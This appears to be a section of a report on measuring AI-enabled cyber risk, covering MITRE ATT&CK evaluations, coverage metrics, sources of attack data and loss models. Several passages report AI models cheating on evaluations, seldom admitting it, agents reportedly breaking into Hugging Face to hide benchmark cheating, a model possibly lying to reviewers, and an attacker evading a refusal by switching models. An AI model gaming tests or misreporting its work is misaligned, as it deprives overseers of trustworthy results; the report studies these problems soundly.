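| What is counted | CrowdStrike's result |
|---|---|
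| Main steps, as CrowdStrike counted them | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Substeps that the product recorded | 152 of 174 (87%) |
| Substeps that set off an alarm | 64 of 174 (37%) |

A buyer who wants records for investigating a break-in might reasonably look at the second row, but one who expects the software to raise the alarm needs the third. Shen and colleagues found similar discrepancies in other vendors' claims. In 2023, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Microsoft all reported 100%, but CrowdStrike and Microsoft counted steps that their products had recorded without an alert, according to Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025).

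Vendors can also tune their products to the test. Techzine calls the test an open-book exam, since MITRE announces the attacker in advance and vendors can adjust their tools along the way. MITRE's Lex Crumpton counters that vendors get a document describing the scope but don't know which techniques the team will choose. MITRE marks detections that appeared only after the vendor changed settings, but Shen and colleagues point out that these marks don't affect the summary figures. A product that needed many changes can therefore look as good as one that needed none.

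MITRE tried to make the 2024 round more realistic by adding more harmless background activity. Techzine reports that some vendors responded with settings that triggered alerts on all kinds of harmless activity, which would have overwhelmed a real security team. According to MITRE, William Booth, who ran the evaluations, said that some products had higher false-positive rates than detection rates. A badly designed product could also have such rates, so Booth's remark doesn't prove that vendors had tuned their products. But SecurityWeek reports that Forrester also lists unrealistic settings among the likely explanations for a claim of 100%.

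The number of participants in the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations fell from 30 in 2022 to 11 in 2025, when Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks did not take part. Selvaraj (2025) wrote in *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations* that Microsoft wanted to concentrate on its security programme and new products. SentinelOne (2025) and Palo Alto Networks (2025) gave similar reasons, saying they needed their engineers for other work.

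In an interview for Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), MITRE's technology chief, Charles Clancy, accepted that the test takes a lot of work. He said that MITRE may have made it too hard and that it had let its preparatory forum with vendors lapse. Igal Gofman of CrowdStrike called the evaluations "vendor theater", although CrowdStrike took part that year.

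None of this shows that the three companies feared a bad result. SentinelOne had reported detecting 108 of 109 steps in 2022, and Palo Alto claimed perfect technique-level detection in its last two rounds. But because the test is voluntary, a vendor that did fear a bad result could withdraw and issue the same statement.

The average score also changes when vendors drop out. Techzine reports that about two-thirds of participants detected less than half of the attack in 2024, while the average detection rate in 2025 was almost 100%. The products may have improved, the new attacks may have been easier to detect, or weaker products may have stayed away. Comparing only the vendors that took part in both years would rule out the last explanation, but the attacks could still have been easier. Clancy warns against using the evaluations to compare years.

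Products that score 100% in the same round can be quite different to use. CrowdStrike and Sophos both reported full detection in 2025. According to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, CrowdStrike generated a handful of detections in each scenario and Sophos generated hundreds, though the console may hide some of these from the user. Sophos was also one of three vendors whose products blocked harmless activity in a test for false alarms.

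MITRE publishes the result for every substep, which is a good defence against much of this criticism. Shen and colleagues could refute the vendor's 100% claim because they had the same data. They also found real improvement between the Carbanak round and the next one, with the average share of visible activity that set off an alarm rising from 69.8% to 85.5% despite the change of attackers. Tuning a product for a test isn't wasted if customers get the improvements too. Buyers could ask for this by requiring vendors to repeat the test with the settings they ship.

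### Coverage as a target

Suppose the manufacturer's security team has time to write ten new detection rules. If each rule fills a different empty cell in the Enterprise matrix, coverage rises by 4.4 percentage points (10 of 227 techniques). If all ten catch new kinds of phishing, which is how the intruder got in, coverage doesn't change, because phishing already counted as covered. A team with a coverage target has a reason to choose the first option even if the second would stop more attacks.

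*How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues) examined the detection rules of three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, as they stood in October 2022. Each product covered between 48% and 55% of techniques. With only the rules that the vendors themselves rated high-risk, Splunk's coverage fell from 52% to 25% and Elastic's from 48% to 26%. About half of the techniques these two products covered therefore depended on rules that a busy analyst would probably leave until last. A single rule can also count towards several techniques, and one of Splunk's was labelled with six.

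A firm can also make its chart greener by buying another product. Together, the three products covered 138 of the 191 techniques (72%), so a consultant could tell a firm with 55% coverage that it had a lot to gain from adding products. Some of that gain may come only from differences in labeling. Elastic and Splunk had nearly identical rules for suspicious use of a standard network tool, but Elastic filed its rule under Command and Control and Splunk under Exfiltration. A firm that bought the second product could gain a green cell without detecting anything new. For 19 of the 37 threats that at least two products targeted by name, no two products shared a technique label.

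The cells are also too coarse to show how well a product detects a technique. Every product in the Carbanak round detected Archive Collected Data, in which an intruder packs up files before stealing them, but only one of 30 detected it in the next round. Shen and colleagues conclude that a technique isn't a suitable unit for measuring coverage, because attackers can carry out the same one in very different ways.

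Other techniques are easy to detect but hard to identify as malicious. Cunningham and Feffer (2026), in *Context to Confidence*, call a technique ambiguous if its usual traces don't show whether the intent was malicious. A rule could flag every instance of such a technique without distinguishing intruders from legitimate users. Forrester's *The MITRE ATT&CK Framework Is Not A Bingo Card* argues that even detecting every form of a technique wouldn't guarantee detecting an attacker.

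To their credit, all three vendors left 53 techniques empty, although they have a financial reason to claim as many cells of the matrix as possible. Virkud and colleagues found sensible reasons for most of these gaps. Some of the techniques take place outside the victim's computers, and rules for others would produce too many false alarms. When vendors report gaps honestly, security teams can look for other ways to cover them.

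Buyers seem to be a bigger problem. A company that assesses cyber risk told Virkud and colleagues that its customers took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure". The researchers also cite a suggestion that insurers may soon consider coverage when they set premiums, which would give firms a direct financial reason to raise their coverage.

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense is working on a better measure. In *Beyond the Heatmap*, Feffer (2026) asks whether a rule tagged with a technique can detect it reliably, in every form that matters, and whether the underlying records are good enough to tell an attack from normal activity. A measure based on these questions would be harder to inflate than a count of techniques marked as covered. Someone would still have to decide which forms matter, and vendors would have a strong interest in that decision.

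### Companies that publish threat figures

Anyone who publishes figures on AI-enabled attacks has to decide which cases to include, how to label them and where to set the thresholds. Suppose a security company has records of 1,000 attacks. It might count 400 as AI-enabled if one AI-written email is enough, but only 30 if an AI agent must have carried out part of the attack. A company that sells protection against AI-enabled attacks would probably prefer to publish the higher figure. That doesn't show it chose the broad definition for that reason, and the broad definition may well be right for a report on phishing.

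An AI company that reports a lot of misuse looks vigilant, but it is also admitting that criminals find its product useful. Anthropic could therefore have had reasons to want its ARiES risk scores to come out high or low, so we can't tell from its interests alone which way the scores might be biased.

OpenAI's withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified is another mixed case. Progress on the test had slowed, which gave OpenAI a reason to prefer a different one. But to make its argument, OpenAI had to show that its own model had memorized the answers to a benchmark it had helped create. It published examples of the contamination and the faulty tests, which readers can judge without knowing the company's motives.

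Odd labels are poor evidence of manipulation, because honest analysts disagree so much. Virkud and colleagues compared how products labeled 37 threats, and the products agreed on only 37 of 296 technique labels, or 12.5%. The researchers considered many of the conflicting labels equally valid. A publisher could therefore pick whichever label suits it, and outsiders would find this very hard to prove.

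The reporting biases that MITRE warns about in *ATT&CK Sightings* can also skew figures, even when no one intends it. One is a preference for new techniques, which probably inflates current counts of AI-enabled attacks, since an attack with AI makes a better report than one without.

Proving distortion requires evidence that the publisher's interests changed the result, such as records of a company moving a threshold after seeing the figures. Independent analysts could also label the same cases without knowing who published them, and find that the original labels erred consistently in the publisher's favour. Anthropic did not say how many accounts it had in each half-year, which makes its trend harder to interpret but doesn't prove distortion. Publishers could avoid much of the suspicion by setting their definitions before they count and giving results for more than one threshold.

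### What the remedies leave unsolved

OpenAI's answer to contamination is to pay experts to write private tests. Until it has more of them, it recommends SWE-bench Pro, a newer public benchmark. OpenAI found less contamination on it, and found no model that could reproduce a complete repair word for word. But private tests are harder for outsiders to check, and keeping them private does not fix bad grading. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench was not public and included private tasks, yet it had the highest rate of successful cheating of the benchmarks CAISI examined.

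Replacing the tasks regularly, as MITRE's evaluations do by using new attackers each time, limits what vendors can prepare for but makes it hard to tell whether products are improving. Exam boards deal with this by secretly reusing a few old questions, and the designers of cyber tests could do the same. They would have to keep the repeated tasks secret for years, and those tasks would slowly become outdated.

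Closing loopholes can make a test less realistic. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says that the centre now runs its programming tests offline and lets models in cyber tests install software and visit only approved websites. This stops the models from looking up most solutions. Real attackers can look up whatever they like, so a model might perform better for them than it does in the test. CAISI also rewrote its instructions to state the rules clearly, because when a rule is vague, a model's score can depend on how it interprets the rule rather than on its skill.

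Outside graders mean that companies no longer mark their own work, but they can't make a company take part or stop it from advertising one flattering number, as MITRE's experience shows. They also need time to check results carefully, and AISI warns that pressure to keep up with new models may make this difficult. AISI also notes that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, another organisation that tests AI models.

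Published run logs let other people find mistakes that the graders missed. SWE-bench's maintainers host the logs behind its leaderboard, so when users discovered a loophole, they could work out how much it had affected earlier results. CAISI had allowed internet access during the test, and learned from other evaluators' logs that they had not. Publishing logs is probably the best remedy available without data on real attacks, because it works even for a form of cheating that nobody had thought of at the time.

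But logs are long, and a model's own account of them is unreliable. In AISI's experiments, models often didn't mention cheating in their written reasoning, and when asked about it they described it as wrong less than half the time. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber test in July 2026, the independent reviewers relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts and couldn't rule out that one model had lied. Publishing logs can also reveal the answers to future test-takers. CAISI suggests publishing them for only a representative subset of tasks, which protects the test but leaves part of the result unchecked.

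The remaining remedy is to check scores against later incidents, as the bank does with its loans. A security vendor could record each customer's coverage at the start of the year and see whether those with higher coverage had fewer break-ins. A coverage figure inflated by useless rules would do badly in this check. A tester of AI models could predict which kinds of attack will become more common, publish the prediction and check it a year later.

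These checks need many incidents. Suppose a vendor follows 200 customers and ten of them suffer a break-in, four in the half with higher coverage and six in the other half. If coverage made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about three times in four. A vendor with many thousands of customers could record enough incidents, but it would also have to allow for differences between customers. Banks may buy better software and also attract more attackers, which could make good software look useless. Firms with better detection also discover more of their break-ins, so the best-protected customers could appear in the vendor's records to be broken into most often.

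## What different sources of real-world data can see

Checking a score against later break-ins requires records of those break-ins, and for AI-enabled attacks the records must also show that the attacker used AI. One organisation seldom has both kinds of evidence, because the AI company has the attacker's conversations with its model and the victim has the login records. Each source also misses some kinds of attackers more than others, and collecting more records from the same source doesn't correct this.

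| Source | What it contains | Attackers it tends to miss | How analysts know about the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI provider's logs | Requests, answers and many of an agent's commands | Users of other models | Directly |
| Victim's network logs | Logins, programs run, data sent out | Those who never attacked that victim or left no trace | From pace and pattern, if at all |
| Incident response | What investigators reconstruct after a break-in | Those whose victims never called for help | From code style, tools and links to known servers |
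| Recovered attacker files | Prompts, scripts, stolen data, failed attempts | Careful attackers | Directly, if the prompts survive |
| Honeypots (decoy systems) | Everything an intruder does to the decoy | Those who pick their victims individually | From speed and reactions to planted text |
| Yearly breach reports | Cases pooled from many contributors | Those whom the contributors missed | Depends on the contributor |

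### The request and the intrusion

For most techniques, MITRE suggests records that a defender could search. MITRE's *Detection of Query Public AI Services* (2026) offers little for detecting an intruder who asks a chatbot about a target, because much of the activity "takes place outside the visibility of the target organization". MITRE advises looking at related stages of the attack instead, such as Initial Access. If an intruder asks a chatbot who works in the manufacturer's accounts department, the manufacturer can see the email that follows but not the query, and the email would look the same if the intruder had found the clerk's name on the company's website.

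The AI provider, by contrast, sees the request but often not the target or the outcome. A request for a program that collects passwords doesn't show whose passwords the user wants, or whether the program ever ran. The provider sees more when the attacker uses an agent, because an agent needs the result of one command to choose the next, and those results pass through the provider's systems. Even then, the provider's records may contain a model's false claims of success, as happened in the GTG-1002 spying operation.

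Outsiders may also be unable to check what a provider has seen. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports that independent researchers disputed Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 because it included no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders recognise an attack.

Every operation in Check Point's digest was discovered through the attackers' own security mistakes or an AI provider's monitoring, not through the victims' defences. But a digest of AI-enabled attacks can only include cases where somebody found the AI, so defences may have stopped many other attacks that nobody knew were AI-enabled.

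### The breach of Mexican government bodies

The Mexican breach is the best case for comparing these sources because the security company Gambit Security later recovered the attacker's own records from servers the attacker controlled. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, the attacker reached tax, civil registry, vehicle and electoral systems. Researchers learned what had happened only from the recovered files, according to Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental*.

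The files included 1,088 prompts, which led AI to run 5,317 commands in 34 sessions. The victims' logs may have recorded the effects of some commands, but they couldn't have contained the prompts.

Dragos helped with part of the investigation and analysed more than 350 of the files, most of them scripts written by AI. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Claude planned the intrusion and wrote, ran and improved the tools, including a 17,000-line program with 49 modules, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the collected data and produced structured output in Spanish. In Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*, Curtis Simpson of Gambit said the thousands of resulting reports specified which internal targets to attack next and which credentials to use. The attacker then used the GPT output to give new Claude sessions their tasks.

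Only the attacker's files showed the full loop between the two models. Anthropic's logs would have contained the hacking, but Anthropic might not have been able to trace where the instructions came from. OpenAI's logs would have contained a lot of server data and requests to analyse it. An analyst could assign many ATT&CK techniques to the Claude sessions and perhaps only a few to the GPT sessions, even though the GPT reports helped to steer the attack.

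The files also leave open how many people were involved, because a saved prompt shows what was typed but not how many people did the typing. Check Point describes a single operator, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes a small group.

Published counts of the victims differ too:

| Account | Victims |
|---|---|
| ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* (2026), 4 March | At least 10 government agencies, including one financial institution |
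| Live Science and Check Point, both citing Gambit | Nine government agencies |
| Dragos | 11 government organisations and a municipal water utility |

Check Point was still using nine in May, so the count doesn't simply rise as the investigation goes on. Definitions probably explain most of the difference. Nine agencies and a financial institution make ten, and "organisations" is broader than "agencies", so Dragos may have included bodies that Gambit left out. All of these counts are compatible with at least nine government agencies and a water utility.

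The number of people affected is even less certain. Live Science quotes a figure of 195 million identities and tax records, but Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the figure must count records. Some of these probably belong to companies or dead people, or are duplicates.

In January 2026, the attacker broke into the office network of the water utility serving the Monterrey area and had Claude explore it. Claude found a server that connected this network to the industrial systems and tried a long list of passwords on the server's login page. None of them worked, and Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had reached the control systems.

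A count of techniques from the provider's logs would include this as an attempt on industrial controls. The utility's own logs might show a burst of failed logins, which is an everyday event on many networks. Only the combination shows an AI-led attempt on a water supplier that a password stopped. (Dragos points out that the techniques were familiar and that AI mainly made them faster to use.)

### What attackers leave on their machines

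Attackers' files have become a separate source of data because programming agents save logs of their users' prompts. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, by the networking company Cisco's security research group, Talos, examines a large collection of such files. These files show failures and changes of plan that other sources usually miss.

In one case, a Spanish-speaking attacker tried for some time to persuade a model to look for weaknesses in an app. The model refused, so the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. The first provider's logs would have ended with the refusal, and an analyst who relied on them would have recorded a blocked attempt.

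In another case, the attacker had a list of 9,180 target machines, but the stolen data appeared to come from only 54 of them. Counting targets would therefore give 170 times as many victims as counting thefts.

Recovered files are often incomplete. For the attacker with 9,180 targets, Talos found the finished tools and the instructions written for the AI, but no conversations. A third attacker hijacked other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency and used AI throughout the server, but nothing in the recovered conversations links that use to the mining tools. Counting that operation as AI-enabled would mean guessing how the tools were made.

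It can also be hard to tell whether the user was a criminal. One Brazilian operator had AI run more than 500 commands in 64 sessions. Some of the files suggested paid security testing, but others made Talos doubt that all of the work was authorised. A provider that bans accounts based on their requests has to make the same judgement, often with less evidence.

Talos could read these files only because people had left them behind, so the collection misses careful attackers. If beginners make more mistakes, the sample is biased towards them. Talos did find some very capable operators, but the mix of skills in the collection is still a poor guide to the mix among attackers in general.

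### How uneven detection distorts a count

Detection bias arises when some kinds of behaviour are more likely to be noticed than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people use AI to write malware and 200 use it inside a victim's network. An AI provider detects 50% of the malware writers and 10% of those inside networks:

| | Actual number | Detected by the provider | Detected by incident responders |
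|---|---|---|---|
| Writing malware | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 20 (2%) |
| Working inside a network | 200 | 20 (10%) | 80 (40%) |
| Ratio | 5 to 1 | 25 to 1 | 1 to 4 |

The provider's data show a ratio of 25 to 1, but the true ratio is 5 to 1. Incident responders seldom see malware that its author never used, so they would reach the opposite conclusion from the same population, even if both they and the provider classified every case correctly.

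Detection bias could partly explain the low share of lateral movement on Anthropic's map of banned accounts, though nobody outside the company can tell how much. Changes in detection can also create false trends. If the provider in the example improved its detection rate inside networks from 10% to 30%, its count would triple from 20 to 60 while the actual number stayed at 200.

If the detection rate is known, dividing the count by it gives the corrected total, so a count of 20 at a 10% detection rate becomes 200. Detection rates are almost never known, but they can sometimes be estimated from the overlap between two sources. Suppose a provider identifies 100 intruders, incident responders identify 50, and ten appear on both lists. The provider caught ten of the responders' 50, or 20%. If it also catches 20% of all intruders, there are about 500 (100 divided by 0.2).

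This method comes from wildlife surveys, where biologists mark some animals, release them and count how many turn up in the next catch. It assumes that being caught once doesn't make an animal more or less likely to be caught again. That assumption is doubtful for intruders, because a careless one is more likely to appear on both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. With 25 shared names instead of ten, the estimate would fall to 200. The method also requires identifying when an account and an intruder belong to the same person, which is possible only if the two sources share data.

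### Google's reports in 2026

Google has an unusually broad view because it has both Gemini's logs and Mandiant's investigations of break-ins. Its reports on attackers' use of AI changed a good deal during 2026. In February, Google described attackers as beginning to show interest in building agents. It had still seen no attack that was autonomous from beginning to end in September, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*, but it announced one in November.

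Google can find AI use without logs from the AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a criminal group's exploit for a previously unknown flaw, the first such exploit that Google believed was developed with AI. Google doesn't think the group used Gemini, so it had no conversation to read. It concluded with high confidence that the group had used AI because the code had a textbook-like layout, many explanatory notes and an invented severity rating.

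The invented rating is good evidence of AI use, because a criminal would have little reason to make one up. Neat code with many comments is weaker evidence and is getting weaker. As more programmers use AI for ordinary work, AI-style passages will turn up in more malware, including malware whose author copied them from somewhere else. The method would also miss an attacker who removed these signs from the code.

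The May report also lists 13 ATT&CK techniques and sub-techniques that AI directly helped with. Nine belong to the preparatory stages, Reconnaissance and Resource Development, and none to Discovery or Lateral Movement. This resembles Anthropic's finding that attackers mostly used Claude to prepare, but it is only partly independent support because Gemini's logs probably miss much the same kinds of activity as Claude's.

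The September report described attackers who used agents to take over a cloud system and then plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials, all in less than six hours. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google's chief analyst John Hultquist makes that assumption. If he is right, the share of attacks that are "AI-enabled" is close to 100% and no longer very informative. Analysts would need to record how much the AI did, as Sophos does with its three grades.

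Russian-speaking hackers carried out the autonomous attack in the November report. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that they built a system of several AI agents that watches for security updates to popular software, works out what each update fixes and attacks systems that still have the flaw. Google, which calls the system exploit_agent, found Russian comments in the code. Victim data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites.

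Like the Mexican files, this evidence came from the attackers' side. Code can show that a system was built to run unattended, but confirming that nobody stepped in during a particular attack requires a record of the run, which an outsider may not have in full. Google's analysts believe no human took part at any stage, and they are better placed to judge than anyone else who has commented, but "first" here can only mean the first that Google found.

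Google also saw attackers use multi-agent frameworks that anyone can download. These programs divide an attack among several AI agents, and many were written for authorised security tests. Attackers used two of them, Cairn and PentAGI, against an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia. *Agentic AI frameworks push hacking threat to 'inflection point,' Google warns* (Geller, 2026) quotes Google as seeing a move "beyond manual prompting" to such frameworks.

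Four days earlier, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, had published *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), also about Cairn. The two reports may describe some of the same attacks, so counting reports could count those attacks twice. The Mexican case could also be counted more than once. Unit 42 links it to later activity that it tracks as CL-CRI-1131 and that another company, CloudSEK, calls Operation Escaneo, so a database that treated each name as a separate actor would be wrong.

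### Microsoft's case inside an internet provider

Microsoft's December findings come closer to the victim's view. *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026) describes an intrusion at an unnamed internet provider. According to *Microsoft Links Linux Intrusion at Internet Provider to AI-Assisted Activity* (Cerrudo, 2026), Microsoft established the use of AI by linking the attackers' infrastructure to CyberStrikeAI, a platform for AI-assisted security testing.

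Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) reports that the operation was querying subscriber records within seven minutes of the first recovered command and had put hidden control programs on three more servers within 13 minutes. When direct connections out of the network failed, the operation set up a relay inside it. Data collection, expansion to other servers and work on the relay overlapped, and the episode lasted a few hours before it was contained.

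Clues like these could let victims recognise orchestration without seeing prompts. A single person would struggle to do three jobs at once and work round a failed connection within minutes, but a team with good scripts might manage it, so the link to CyberStrikeAI is firmer evidence. Microsoft also warns that its timings leave out any preparation before the first event, which may have taken the attackers weeks.

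Microsoft says AI assisted parts of the work but does not call the operation fully autonomous. ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) reports that Microsoft saw the same habits in seven other intrusions, whose victims included a government body, a national rail operator and two universities. Similar habits make AI use in those cases plausible, but they are weaker evidence than a link to the attackers' console.

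### Attackers missing from providers' logs

An AI provider's logs cover only the people who use its models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and an attacker who runs one on their own computer leaves no logs with any provider. If the attacker rents the model through an online service instead, that service may have logs, but it may not look for misuse or publish what it finds.

Attackers already have reasons to make this change. The OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) describes how a hacker combined DeepSeek's model with an open-source agent, while Western AI platforms refused such tasks. In November, the FBI warned about ARTEX, another attack framework that began as a testing tool. Decipher quotes the FBI's finding that Chinese models, mainly from DeepSeek, were the most common in copies of ARTEX that attackers ran. The FBI attributes this to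 the models' balance of ability and low cost, and to their lack of visible safeguards when users describe the work as security testing.

Better safeguards can therefore make a provider's figures look better without reducing attacks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of 1,000 attackers use models from companies that publish their findings. A year later there are 2,000 attackers, but only 30% use those models. The companies have 600 attackers on their systems in both years, so readers of reports based on their logs could conclude that nothing has changed.

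Some attackers keep using the big AI providers but are hard to identify. Google's May report describes relay services that pool many accounts, which can hide one person's pattern of use. Other attackers use keys stolen from legitimate customers. Check Point describes an operation called Bissa, with more than 900 confirmed break-ins, that collected keys to AI services along with other credentials.

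Bissa's own use of AI would also have been easy to overlook. The operator used Claude to explain and repair the scanning software and to help sort the results, while ordinary code carried out the break-ins. Anthropic's logs would have contained a lot of debugging, and the 900 victims would have seen an exploit with no sign of AI. Researchers discovered the AI use because the operator had left a server exposed.

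Self-run frameworks create evidence elsewhere because they need servers and control panels, which investigators can sometimes find, as the FBI and Microsoft did. If attackers keep moving to these tools, more of the published cases will come from seized or exposed servers and fewer from providers' logs. The published cases would then contain more work inside networks, even if attackers' habits stayed the same.

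### Decoys and yearly breach reports

A honeypot is a computer set up to be attacked. No customer or employee has a reason to log in to it, so almost all activity on it is uninvited, and it records failed attempts as well as successful ones. Like a provider's logs, it doesn't depend on a real victim noticing the attack or an attacker making a mistake. It can also detect attackers regardless of which model they use. A system such as exploit_agent, which attacks any unpatched machine it finds, should eventually reach a well-placed honeypot.

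Honeypots are much worse at catching attackers who choose their victims. The intruder who wrote to the manufacturer's accounts clerk would not have come across a honeypot unless the manufacturer had put one inside its own network. Identifying AI is also difficult. Designers can measure how fast a visitor responds, or plant text that a person would ignore but a language model might act on. But a script can respond as fast as an AI agent, and an agent may ignore the text. Honeypots are therefore better for finding some definite cases of AI use than for estimating what share of all attacks use AI.

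Yearly breach reports cover a broad range of incidents. Verizon's review pools cases from many contributors, such as investigators and insurers, so the peculiarities of any one contributor's data have less effect. The 2026 edition also includes Anthropic's data on banned accounts, which lets readers compare what people asked an AI to do with what intruders did to victims.

Publishing Anthropic's data on banned accounts and the breach cases in one report doesn't connect them. To say what share of breaches involved Claude, someone would have to match banned accounts to particular victims. Verizon has now analyzed Anthropic's data too, but the data still come from one provider, and the contributors of breach cases usually can't tell whether an intruder used AI. A technique that is common in both datasets may be one where AI helps attackers a lot, or it may be common whether or not they use AI.

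### More attacks or better visibility

Between September and November 2026, Google went from having seen no fully autonomous attack to having found one. Attackers may have first carried one out that autumn, or they may have done so earlier, on a server that nobody had found yet. Bissa had been running since September 2025, but researchers didn't publish their account of it until April 2026. A chart of AI-enabled attacks by publication date would place it seven months too late, and a rush of such discoveries could be mistaken for an increase in attacks.

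Analysts also find more once they know what to look for. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published by Google and Mandiant on 30 October, gave advice on dealing with these frameworks. The reports from Unit 42, the FBI, Google and Microsoft followed within about five weeks. Some of those investigations were surely under way already, but companies that have just learned to recognise a tool tend to find it, including in old records.

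The new tools may also be easier to notice, since Otto reports that they trade stealth for speed and leave noisy traces. If a noisy agent is five times as likely to be caught as a stealthy human attacker, agents will make up a much larger share of known intrusions than of all intrusions.

Changes in visibility can't fully explain the shift towards agent-run attacks, because several organisations with different kinds of access reported it. Google had files from the attackers' server, the FBI had examined copies of ARTEX, and Microsoft had traces from inside a victim's network. The frameworks also became much more available, and attackers couldn't have used ARTEX before it existed. Agent-run attacks have therefore very likely increased, but none of these sources observes attacks consistently enough to measure the increase.

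Google's count of zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about them, has the same weakness. Google counted 22 in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The rise is large, but it is based on one busy month and includes only known cases, and the count doesn't show how many of the attackers used AI. Defenders now also use AI to search for flaws and intrusions, so they may be catching cases they would have missed in 2025.

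Counts of attack code are even easier to misread. After the makers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and Google thinks they were probably AI-generated. A count of published exploits would have risen sharply, mostly because of code that couldn't harm anyone.

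## From counts and scores to an organisation's exposure

A published exploit that doesn't work costs its targets nothing, while one that works can stop a factory for weeks. To get from counts and scores to exposure, someone has to combine the number of attacks, their chances and the damage in one calculation:

Expected yearly loss = the sum, over all attack scenarios, of attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss if it does

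A scenario is a kind of attack on a kind of target, such as ransomware against a mid-sized manufacturer. Scenarios shouldn't overlap. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which models the harm from AI-enabled attacks, notes that stolen credentials can be used in ransomware attacks, so a firm that lists credential theft and ransomware as separate scenarios may count one loss twice.

| Term | Taxonomy | Misuse dataset | Capability benchmark |
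|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Names the possible steps | Shows some of the uses of AI that occur | Shows which steps a model may manage |
| Attempts per year | Nothing | Hints at trends, seldom at targets | Nothing directly |
| Chance of success | Nothing | Little, as outcomes are mostly unknown | Performance under test conditions |
| Loss per success | Nothing | Almost nothing | Nothing |

None of the three shows how well a particular firm's defences work or what a break-in would cost it. The firm can estimate the cost itself, from its payroll and what a day of lost production would cost, but the chance that an attack will succeed is harder to estimate. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) observes that researchers have often modelled the money lost in cyber incidents, while estimates of their likelihood remain largely qualitative.

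Suppose that a successful attack costs the manufacturer $500,000. All the numbers here are invented:

| Situation | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20 | 2% | $200,000 |
| Attackers get a better AI model | 40 | 3% | $600,000 |
| The firm then improves its defences | 40 | 0.5% | $100,000 |

The attackers' model has the same benchmark score in the last two rows, but the expected loss differs by a factor of six. The firm ends up with half its original exposure, even though its attackers have a better model and try twice as often.

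### A model that turns benchmark scores into dollars

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues tried to fill in every term. The work comes mainly from SaferAI, which studies how to manage AI risks. It covers nine scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a method, ranging from amateurs sending scam emails to the most capable states spying on other governments.

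The team split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes in a year. This separates new attackers whom AI has attracted from existing attackers who make more attempts because of it.

They estimated an attack's chance of success by dividing it into ATT&CK tactics and keeping only those whose failure would make the whole attack fail. They then estimated the chance of completing each step, given success at the one before, and multiplied the results. Suppose an intruder has a 20% chance of getting in, a 50% chance of obtaining an administrator's rights, a 50% chance of reaching the file server and an 80% chance of encrypting it. The whole attack succeeds 4% of the time. If AI raises the chance of getting in to 30%, the attack's chance of success rises to 6%, but if AI instead makes the encryption certain to work, it rises only to 5%.

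This product often has no separate term for preparation. The team sometimes treated Reconnaissance and Resource Development as certain to succeed, because an attacker who fails at them never starts. Better preparation then has to be represented elsewhere in the model, for example as a more convincing email that raises the chance of getting in. Most of the Claude use on Anthropic's map of banned accounts would therefore enter the model only indirectly.

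The team first estimated values for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. They used incident reports, government and police figures and security companies' data, much of it two or three years old, and had an expert check each scenario. To get from a model's test results to new values, they chose two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. In BountyBench, a model must find, exploit or repair real software flaws. They ranked the tasks by difficulty, then asked experts how likely a given step would be if attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to a certain point in the ranking. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes an earlier attempt at this with Cybench and a single probability, and the companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the general method.

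The questions took a lot of work to answer. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For one scenario, ransomware against small companies, each expert had to make 50 estimates, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence for each. They discussed their answers in a workshop led by superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, and then made all their estimates again. According to SaferAI's own summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one scenario costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks.

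The team therefore used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the other eight, prompting it to answer as five invented experts. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. A program then drew random values from the estimates many times, taking all the values in each draw from the same expert, to produce a range of possible yearly losses.

### What the model found

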